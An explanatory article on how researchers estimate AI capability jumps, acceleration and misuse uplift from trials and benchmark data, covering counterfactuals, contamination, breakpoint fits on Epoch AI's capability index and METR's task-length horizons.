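# Estimating AI capability jumps and misuse uplift from observed data

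## What is being estimated and when data can reveal it

Estimating AI capability jumps and misuse uplift means trying to quantify how fast AI systems improve, whether a particular new model broke with the earlier trend, and how much these systems add to what a malicious or unskilled person can do. Researchers base these estimates on benchmark scores, controlled experiments, companies' internal records and incident reports. Companies, governments and outside evaluators want the estimates because many safety policies require stronger protections once a model, or a company's rate of progress, passes a stated threshold.

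Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several such thresholds. One applies if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI in the research, provided that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. Two others concern chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The first covers systems that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy these weapons. The second covers systems that let a well-funded team develop novel ones without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

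Most of the difficulty comes from the words "significantly" and "otherwise". Any claim that AI helped implies a comparison with what statisticians call the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or systems without that AI. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Another company could choose a world with no AI at all, or one in which its competitors' current models stay on sale, and it would get a different estimate for the same model.

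### An invented trial

Suppose a research group recruits 200 people with no lab experience and asks them to complete a harmless but fiddly lab procedure. The group randomly assigns 100 of them to use an AI assistant and the internet, and the other 100, the control group, to use the internet alone. After eight weeks, 30 people in the AI group and 20 in the control group have succeeded.

The estimand is the quantity a study is meant to estimate, and researchers should state it before they choose a method. In this trial, it is how much eight weeks of access to the assistant, in addition to the internet, changes the average chance of success on this procedure for people like the participants. Let Y(1) be 1 if a person would succeed with the assistant and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same person's result without it. The estimand is then E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over the population.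 Nobody can observe both results for one person.

An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate of the estimand from data. The obvious one here is to subtract the control group's success rate from the AI group's, which gives 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. The estimand is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, would determine it given an unlimited sample. Random assignment makes that possible here because only chance decided who got the assistant, so the control group's success rate can stand in for what the AI group's would have been without it. If the volunteers had picked their own groups, the keener ones might have been more likely to choose the assistant, and the difference in success rates would then combine the effect of the assistant with the effect of keenness.

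Uplift is the change in performance that access to AI causes, but the word is used loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, notes that "uplift" suggests improvement, whereas a "treatment effect" can be zero or negative. It also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for gains between model versions, without involving human participants. When estimating uplift, it is safer to allow for negative values, because some trials find that access to AI reduces performance.

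Researchers can state uplift as a difference (ten percentage points in the invented trial) or as a ratio (0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5). The same difference gives a much larger ratio when people in the control group rarely succeed. The table below holds the difference at ten points.

| Control successes (of 100) | AI-group successes (of 100) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 10 points | 1.2 |
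| 20 | 30 | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 points | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 points | 11 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 points | undefined |

The ratio is 11 with one success in the control group, and a second lucky success there would have cut it to 5.5. Biosecurity trials usually have so few successes because the tasks that matter for weapons are hard for novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which 4 of 77 people with AI models finished the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 with the internet only. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

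That is a reason to report the raw counts beside any ratio, but not to drop ratios. The difference in the chance of success, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the expected extra successes. The ratio gives the factor by which successes grow. If AI raises someone's chance from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, it triples the chance and adds two expected successes per 100,000 attempts. A threshold set on one measure could therefore be crossed while a threshold set on the other is still far off.

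### A jump or an acceleration

The pace of AI progress has no control group. Nobody can run 2026 again without AI-assisted research, so analysts take the earlier trend as the counterfactual and look for a departure from it. A common form of the equation is:

y = a + bt + d·1[t ≥ T] + g·(t − T)·1[t ≥ T]

The symbol y stands for a model's capability score, t for its release date, and T for the breakpoint, the date at which the trend changes. The term 1[t ≥ T] equals 1 from the breakpoint onwards and 0 before it. Scores start at a and climb by b a month until T, when they step up by d and then climb by b + g a month. The one-time rise d is a capability jump, and g, the lasting increase in the rate, is an acceleration. Nobody can observe general capability directly, so the score is usually latent, meaning statisticians infer it from a model's results on many tests.

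A rule about a doubled pace requires g to be at least as large as b, whatever the size of d. Over a short window, though, a jump can look just like a doubled pace. If the old trend is one point a month and scores also jump once by four points, they rise by eight points in the four months that contain the jump, twice the usual amount. Over a year, they rise by 16 points instead of the usual 12, which is only a third more.

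It takes surprisingly many models to distinguish a jump from an acceleration. Suppose the old trend rises one point a month, and three models released two, four and six months after T score 3, 4 and 5 points above it. The best-fitting pure jump, d = 4, misses the three scores by 1, 0 and 1 points. The best-fitting pure acceleration, g = 0.93, misses them by 1.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If each score has a typical measurement error of one point, these fits are too similar to favor either explanation. But a year after T, the jump puts models 4 points above the old trend, while the acceleration puts them 11 points above it, with the monthly pace nearly doubled.

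Fitting both terms at once still leaves each of them uncertain. With d = 2 and g = 0.5, the fitted line passes through all three points exactly, but the 95% interval for g runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so the new pace could be a little slower than the old one or more than twice as fast. The interval for d runs from −1 to 5. Adding a fourth model, eight months after T and 5 points above the old line, changes little. The best pure jump is then within 1.3 points of every score, and the best pure acceleration is within 1.5. These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat the old trend and the date T as known. In practice, people tend to pick T after noticing a surprising model, which makes a change of trend easier to find than it should be.

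If there is only one model after the breakpoint, even a perfect measurement of its score would give only the sum d + g·(t − T), not the separate values of d and g. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, as a capability jump, and then works out what would follow if progress continued at the same speed. That projection needs a large g, which a single release cannot establish. Longer records help somewhat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, several other curves also fit well for any single measure, and Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

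Waiting for more data would settle many of these cases. In the invented example, six models over a year would narrow the interval for g to about ±0.23, enough to distinguish no acceleration from a near-doubling. But the people who set thresholds may not be able to wait that long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) observes that by the time a benchmark trend turns upwards, the research behind the models responsible has already been done.

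### Errors that more data cannot remove

The invented trial found an uplift of ten points, but with 100 people in each group the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22. The interval is wide because the result depends partly on which people happened to take part. This sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 6 to 14.

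Now suppose that some of the control group use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, lists several ways this can happen: search engines have AI built in, participants may turn to a commercial chatbot after hours, and people who know each other may share what they learn. If half of the control group uses AI and gets the full benefit, the group's success rate rises from 20% to 25% and the measured uplift falls to five points. Recruiting 10,000 people for each group would now produce an interval of roughly 4 to 6 points, which excludes the true value of ten. This is an identification failure, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

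The researchers may still be able to narrow the uplift to a range. If they know that at most half of the control group used AI, and if AI helped those people as much as anyone else, the true uplift equals five points divided by the share of the control group that did not use AI. It must then lie between five and ten points. This is called partial identification because the data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range but cannot determine its exact value. More participants would make the estimates of the two ends more precise, but to reduce the range to a single value, the researchers would need to find out who in the control group used AI.

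Researchers disagree about how much formal statistics such trials need. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a strict standard for new causal claims, under which a result counts only if chance alone would produce one so extreme less than 0.5% of the time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision. It recommends that these studies instead aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. Threshold policies weaken this argument against testing, since a company must eventually decide whether it has crossed the threshold. Detailed records of how participants worked are still valuable because they are often the only way to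 discover problems with the trial, such as half the control group having a chatbot at home.

Contamination of this sort is a hazard of experiments, but without an experiment, other identification failures, such as confounding, are more common. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. A company that adopts AI coding tools in the same months in which it doubles its computing power will probably progress faster whatever the tools contribute, and a fitted value of g does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the computing power. Anthropic's rule therefore includes a separate test of cause, meant to exclude doublings that come from more staff, more computing power or general productivity gains.

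Selection bias is error that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the cases of interest. Malicious actors try to keep their behaviour secret (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024, *The PPOu Framework*), so selection bias affects every record of AI misuse. Investigators see only the people they catch, who may well be less skilled than those they miss.

A surrogate outcome is an easily measured result that stands in for the outcome that matters. Test scores are the standard example. Leading language models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues found no significant rise in the share of novices who completed the laboratory work. The benchmark scores were sound measurements, but they did not measure performance at a laboratory bench.

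### From a success rate to a risk

Decisions about misuse concern expected harm, and a simple way to break that down is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

An uplift trial measures only the change in an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that 50 people a year attempt some attack and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the expected number of successes is one every two years. A trial shows that AI doubles the chance to 2%, which raises the expected number to one a year. If AI also makes the attack easy enough to attract people who would never have tried, and attempts rise from 50 to 200, the expected number becomes four a year. That is an eightfold increase, of which the trial measured only the doubling in the chance of success. (The newcomers are probably less able than the original 50, which would lower the average chance, but a trial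 that assigns everyone the task can't measure that effect either.) Attempts may also fall, with no change in the measured uplift, if would-be attackers believe that AI companies monitor their accounts. Harm per success could also change if AI helps an attacker build something worse.

Goldstein and Sastry argue that the likelihood of misuse depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved as well as on the model. They divide the evidence into plausibility (whether a system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use (whether anyone does it). Uplift trials provide evidence of performance. Evidence about the number of attempts comes mainly from observed use, which is subject to the selection bias described above.

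Even the chance of success can differ between a trial and the real world. Volunteers differ from criminals in motivation, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect participants' performance. Attackers also differ in skill. If 90 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten skilled people each have a 5% chance, the novices account for 0.09 expected successes and the skilled people for 0.5. If an AI system triples the novices' chance but does not affect the skilled group's, a trial with only novices would show a threefold increase, while total expected successes would rise by about 30%, from 0.59 to 0.77.

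Anthropic's policy contains both quantities. Its threshold for non-novel weapons concerns significant help to people with basic training, which is close to what a trial can measure. Under the matching recommendation for the industry, developers should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That likelihood depends on both how often people attempt harm and how often they succeed, so a good trial result supports only part of the argument.

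### Estimates and projections

For events that have never happened, the missing terms come from a structural model, a set of equations that describes how causes produce an outcome and can be run for conditions nobody has observed. The three-term product above is a very small one. An analyst who estimates the chance of success from a trial but assumes the figures for attempts and harm has made a projection, even though one input is an estimate. Larger models work the same way, and analysts often run them thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from assumed ranges, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results reflects the ranges the analyst chose, but not the possibility that the equations are wrong.

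Estimates from data also depend on models. The subtraction in the invented trial is valid only if the control group did not use AI. The trend equation assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, and a latent score assumes that one scale can summarise many different skills. The two activities differ in how far anyone can check their assumptions. Researchers can search the control group's browsing logs, and a forecaster who predicted a jump can check the prediction against the next few models. There is no comparable test for the death toll of an attack that has never occurred.

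If a company can meet a threshold based on what it expects, both expectations and observations can count as evidence. Zinner quotes Anthropic's November 2026 determination from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic does not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected that acceleration.

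## The 2024 speed-up in benchmark scores

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the leading AI models began improving on benchmarks almost twice as fast in 2024 as before. The speed-up appears on an index that combines results from different tests, and few models have taken the same ones, so its interpretation depends on how the index works.

### Putting different tests on one scale

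Most benchmarks are informative for only a few months or years. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single test can measure the distance between a model from 2022 and one from 2026. Epoch AI gets around this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one latent score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding and co-authors from Google DeepMind. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is:

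score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference between them into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α, the benchmark's slope, is 1, models one, two and three units above the difficulty score 73%, 88% and 95%. With a steeper slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of capability. Such a benchmark separates similar models well, but Epoch AI expects it to saturate quickly.

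Suppose that an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and that the easy test's difficulty is set at zero. An old model scores 73% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 1. A new model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. That difficulty is unknown, so we can't tell from these two results how far apart the models are. A third model took both tests, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its easy score puts its capability at 2, and its hard score puts it one unit below the hard test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The new model's capability is also 3, two units above the old model's, even though the two models have no test in common.

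The method needs a fair amount of this overlap because the slopes are unknown too. If the hard test's slope were 2, the same 27% would put its difficulty at 2.5, and the gap between the old and new models would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. If scores were exact, a second model that took both tests would be enough to determine the slope, but scores are noisy, so several such models are needed. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, after dropping every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, so most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. The researchers think the method probably overestimates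 how difficult these benchmarks are.

The scores don't determine the zero point or the unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope has no effect either. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 points on Epoch AI's. "Twice as fast" means the same on either scale, but a rate such as "15 points a year" has to be compared with a known gap, such as the roughly 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was released 29 months later.

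### A breakpoint in April 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score yet at release. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and keeping the one with the smallest total squared error. To see how much the result depended on the particular models, it repeatedly resampled the original data at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the lines each time.

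| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as closely as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. AIC favoured a breakpoint with an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1, and BIC with a ratio of 5.7 to 1. In 2,000 resampled datasets, AIC favoured the breakpoint about 90% of the time and BIC about 80%. This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but the size of the change is uncertain. The interval for the ratio of the new pace to the old includes both an increase of less than a third and a tripling, so these data could not show whether a rule about doubling had been met.

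The trend before the breakpoint is less certain than the trend after it. Only six of the 17 models came out before the breakpoint, and four of those appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. Their scores are also imprecise. GPT-3.5, for example, scores 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, though it reports that leaving those models out does not substantially change its conclusions. Ho and colleagues, whose main analysis starts in 2023, also found a breakpoint in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95. When they added older models, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024. The two analyses agree well, but they are not independent confirmations because they use largely the same benchmark scores.

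### False alarms

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They simulated models whose capabilities rose in a straight line until a set date and then rose two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the original rate. Their example had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. They added noise, estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted two lines to the estimates for the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a chosen threshold.

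With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubled pace two to three months after it began. Noise caused most of the delay. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold or eightfold pace hardly any sooner than a doubled one.

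The false alarms are a bigger problem. When the researchers simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the chance that the pace has recently doubled is one in five before anyone looks at the data. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40%, because false alarms would outnumber true ones by three to two. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

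The 2024 breakpoint is better supported than a single alarm would be, because Epoch AI had 20 months of later models and compared the whole fit, not just the ratio of slopes. Even so, the 90% interval for the date was 17 months wide, which suggests that two to three months is optimistic for real data. The simulation assigns models to tests at random. In practice, models tend to take tests from their own era, so there is less overlap between eras.

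### Eight curves and four measures

A search for a breakpoint would probably find one somewhere in the middle even if progress had been speeding up gradually all along. Epoch AI had not compared its two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so in its April 2026 study it compared eight candidate curves. In these curves, y is the score and t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Equation | What happens to the pace |
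|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can change when reasoning models arrive, as can the level |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
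| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures of capability. Two of them, the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, already existed. The time horizon, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI built the other two measures with a version of the logistic equation that works on individual questions. One combines several sets of mathematics problems, and the other uses results from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

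The timing of releases can distort any of these trends. If a company splits one large improvement into five small releases, a curve fitted to releases gives that period five times the weight. Epoch AI therefore prepared each dataset in four ways:

- only models that beat every earlier score;
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score available on each day;
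- a daily series that rises in a straight line from each record to the next.

The main conclusions were the same for all four.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve on data later than the data used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far their predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process to the end of the record, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also checked whether the winner would change if it left out any single model or, for the daily series, any block of a tenth of the data. It counted a rival curve among the best if that curve won in at least 5% of these checks.

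Progress accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the reasoning split was the best predictor across the three. Other accelerating curves predicted any single measure about as well, so the data show that the pace rose after 2023, but not whether it rose once or has kept rising. The difference greatly affects forecasts, because the reasoning split implies one new constant pace, while the hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date.

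Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

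### A jump and a steeper slope

The breakpoint analysis could not have found a jump, because Epoch AI forced the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. In the trend equation, this sets the jump d to zero and leaves only the acceleration g to estimate. The reasoning split fits a separate level and slope for each type of model, so d is the vertical gap between the lines when reasoning models arrive, and g is the difference between their slopes.

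Epoch AI refitted both lines to the ECI using scores from 1 September 2026. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On that day the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6 and the reasoning line at about 137.3, a jump of nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been, and more than 13 of those points came from the steeper slope.

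The jump may also explain why the breakpoint fell in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If there is a step between two lines, a method that has to join them must start the steeper line early. The two lines in Epoch AI's update cross in February 2024 when extended backwards.

But some of the speed-up may have begun before reasoning models. In the same data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next 11 months, to GPT-4.5. A single line through all of these models averages the slow period with the fast one. GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130, so the slow period may be partly due to measurement error. Even so, it is hard to attribute all of the acceleration to reasoning. Epoch AI warns that the split is not clean, because several changes arrived within the same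 few months. Companies were using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The models' dates therefore can't be used to separate the effects of these changes.

The episode also shows why it matters that Anthropic separately tests what caused a speed-up. A rule based only on the pace of progress might have taken effect in 2024, whether or not AI was doing much of the research.

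### Mathematics and programming

The three accelerating measures overlap in what they test. METR's time horizon is based on software-related tasks. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a set of mock competition problems, all of which Ho and colleagues also included in their capability score. Acceleration in three of the four measures is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

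Companies have tried to improve their models at mathematics and programming. A computer can check the answers, which makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. Laboratory procedures are such tasks, so the 2024 acceleration is poor evidence of how quickly models are becoming useful to people attempting them.

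Companies might also train for particular benchmarks without improving much at anything else. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which AI companies had publicly reported results with ten on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the rate they measured. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about a fifth of the time, so it may be due to chance. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also can't detect training aimed at a whole subject, such as programming, because the second group includes programming tests too.

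A single score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If programming tests come to make up more of an index, models that are strong at programming will score higher on it even if the models themselves have not changed.

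### Whether every point is worth the same

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Any claim of acceleration depends on this. A ranking is enough to show that one model is better than another, but "twice as fast" compares the sizes of two gaps, and those sizes come from the logistic function. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the first gain would be about three times the second. Nobody can measure capability apart from the tests to check which assumption is right. IQ scores have the same problem, since the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only by convention.

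A distorted scale could therefore produce an apparent speed-up. The best models had an ECI of about 127 in April 2024. If each point above that level represented a little over half as much capability as each point below it, real progress would have been steady.

The mix of benchmarks may distort the trend. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in or after April 2024, the month of the breakpoint, and many of these test programming, mathematics or multi-step tasks. If the newer tests separate recent models more finely than the older tests separated older ones, and the fitted slopes do not fully correct for this, the change from older to newer tests would look like an acceleration. METR's suite also combines short tasks with much longer ones, so its time horizon could have a similar flaw, which might explain why the two indices agree.

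Public impressions of GPT-5 add a little to the suspicion. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, scores rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people found the later gain less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less striking, and that sparse data make the early scores unreliable. A scale that exaggerates recent gains would also produce this mismatch between scores and impressions.

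The robustness checks published so far address only part of this objection. Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande for fixing the zero and the unit, and the scores changed little. This is reassuring about the fit, but changing the zero and the unit only shifts or rescales the scale, which cannot remove a distortion in the middle of it. They also refitted the scores 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, and the overall rate of progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This rules out one or two benchmarks driving the overall rate, but it doesn't test the change in the rate.

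A more relevant check replaced the logistic S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the method doesn't need the S-curve, but the data also give little reason to prefer either shape. Ho and colleagues compared the versions on how well they fit the scores, not on the size of the 2024 break. Both versions assume that every benchmark follows the same shape apart from its position and slope. The simulations can't test any of this because they start from a linear scale of capability.

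WeirdML V2 is the closest to an independent check because it is a single benchmark, so its scores don't depend on joining older and newer tests. It showed no acceleration. This could be because the speed-up came from joining tests, because models improved faster only at the skills companies trained them for, or because a year of earlier data was too little to reveal a change.

The objection weakens the evidence for the steeper slope more than the evidence for the jump. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model scored about 135. Both models were available at the same time and could be given the same tests, so the joining of old and new benchmarks does not easily explain the gap, although its size in points still depends on the scale. No such direct comparison supports the near-doubling of the slope, which rests on comparing gains in 2023 with gains in 2025, at different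 levels of the scale and mostly on different tests. A clearer answer would need benchmarks that are neither too hard for 2022 models nor too easy for 2026 models, and Epoch AI names the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

### The trend to September 2026

Since the first reasoning models, the ECI has risen steadily, with no clear sign of a second acceleration. In the scores that Epoch AI used for its September 2026 update, the record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in 11 months, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in the following 10 months. Both gains are about 15 points a year. This is some evidence against curves on which the pace keeps rising, or at least against the steeper ones. Measurement error could still hide a slight rise in pace, since the interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

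Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and still held the record on 1 September. Twelve weeks without a new record is not unusual, as almost 15 weeks passed between the records set by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The index tracks the best model from any company, so a single company can be improving faster or slower than the index.

If the line continues, the next record-setting model at the start of 2027 should score about 170, and Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line, but it assumes the line stays straight. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, days before the first reasoning models, the predicted scores were slightly lower than those of the following year's models.

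## Task length as a measure when the hardest tasks run out

A gain of 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. Hours of human work are easier to grasp, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its chart became one of the best known in AI. But METR had very few tasks hard enough for the strongest models of 2026, so its estimates for them depended heavily on assumptions.

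### From human working time to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results tracker, explains how METR measures these lengths. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has produced a reliable time, METR usually uses an expert's estimate.

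The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the logistic function that Epoch AI also uses. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and therefore how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% one:

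80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a curve about as shallow as one with a β of 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is a little over an hour.

A horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work by itself, as one of the original paper's main authors stresses in a January note (METR, 2026). Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced employees. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always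 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### An invented model near the ceiling

Suppose a suite contains 50 tasks that take a person one hour and five that take 16 hours. A model attempts each task once and solves 48 of the short ones (96%) and four of the long ones (80%). With only two lengths, a logistic curve can pass exactly through both success rates. To find the 50% horizon, we have to extend the curve until it falls to 50% at about 137 hours, which is more than eight times the length of the longest task in the suite.

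The table shows how the horizon changes with the number of long tasks the model solves. It also gives the horizon under a Cauchy curve, an alternative METR has tried that allows for more failures on very easy tasks and more successes on very hard ones.

| Long tasks solved (of 5) | Horizon from logistic curve | Horizon from Cauchy curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 | 24 hours | 18 hours |
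| 4 | 137 hours | 29 hours |
| 5 | none | none |

If the model solves two of the five long tasks, the horizon lies between the two task lengths and the two curves give nearly the same estimate. If it solves four, the estimates differ by a factor of almost five, although both curves fit the observed success rates perfectly. Going from three successes to four multiplies the logistic horizon by nearly six. If the model solves all five, its success rate is higher on the long tasks than on the short ones, so neither curve ever falls to 50%.

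Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon. If the model solves four long tasks but only 46 short ones, its logistic horizon rises from 137 hours to about 610, because the worse result on short tasks flattens the curve. METR found the same effect in real data. When it changed Opus 4.6's results to perfect scores on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

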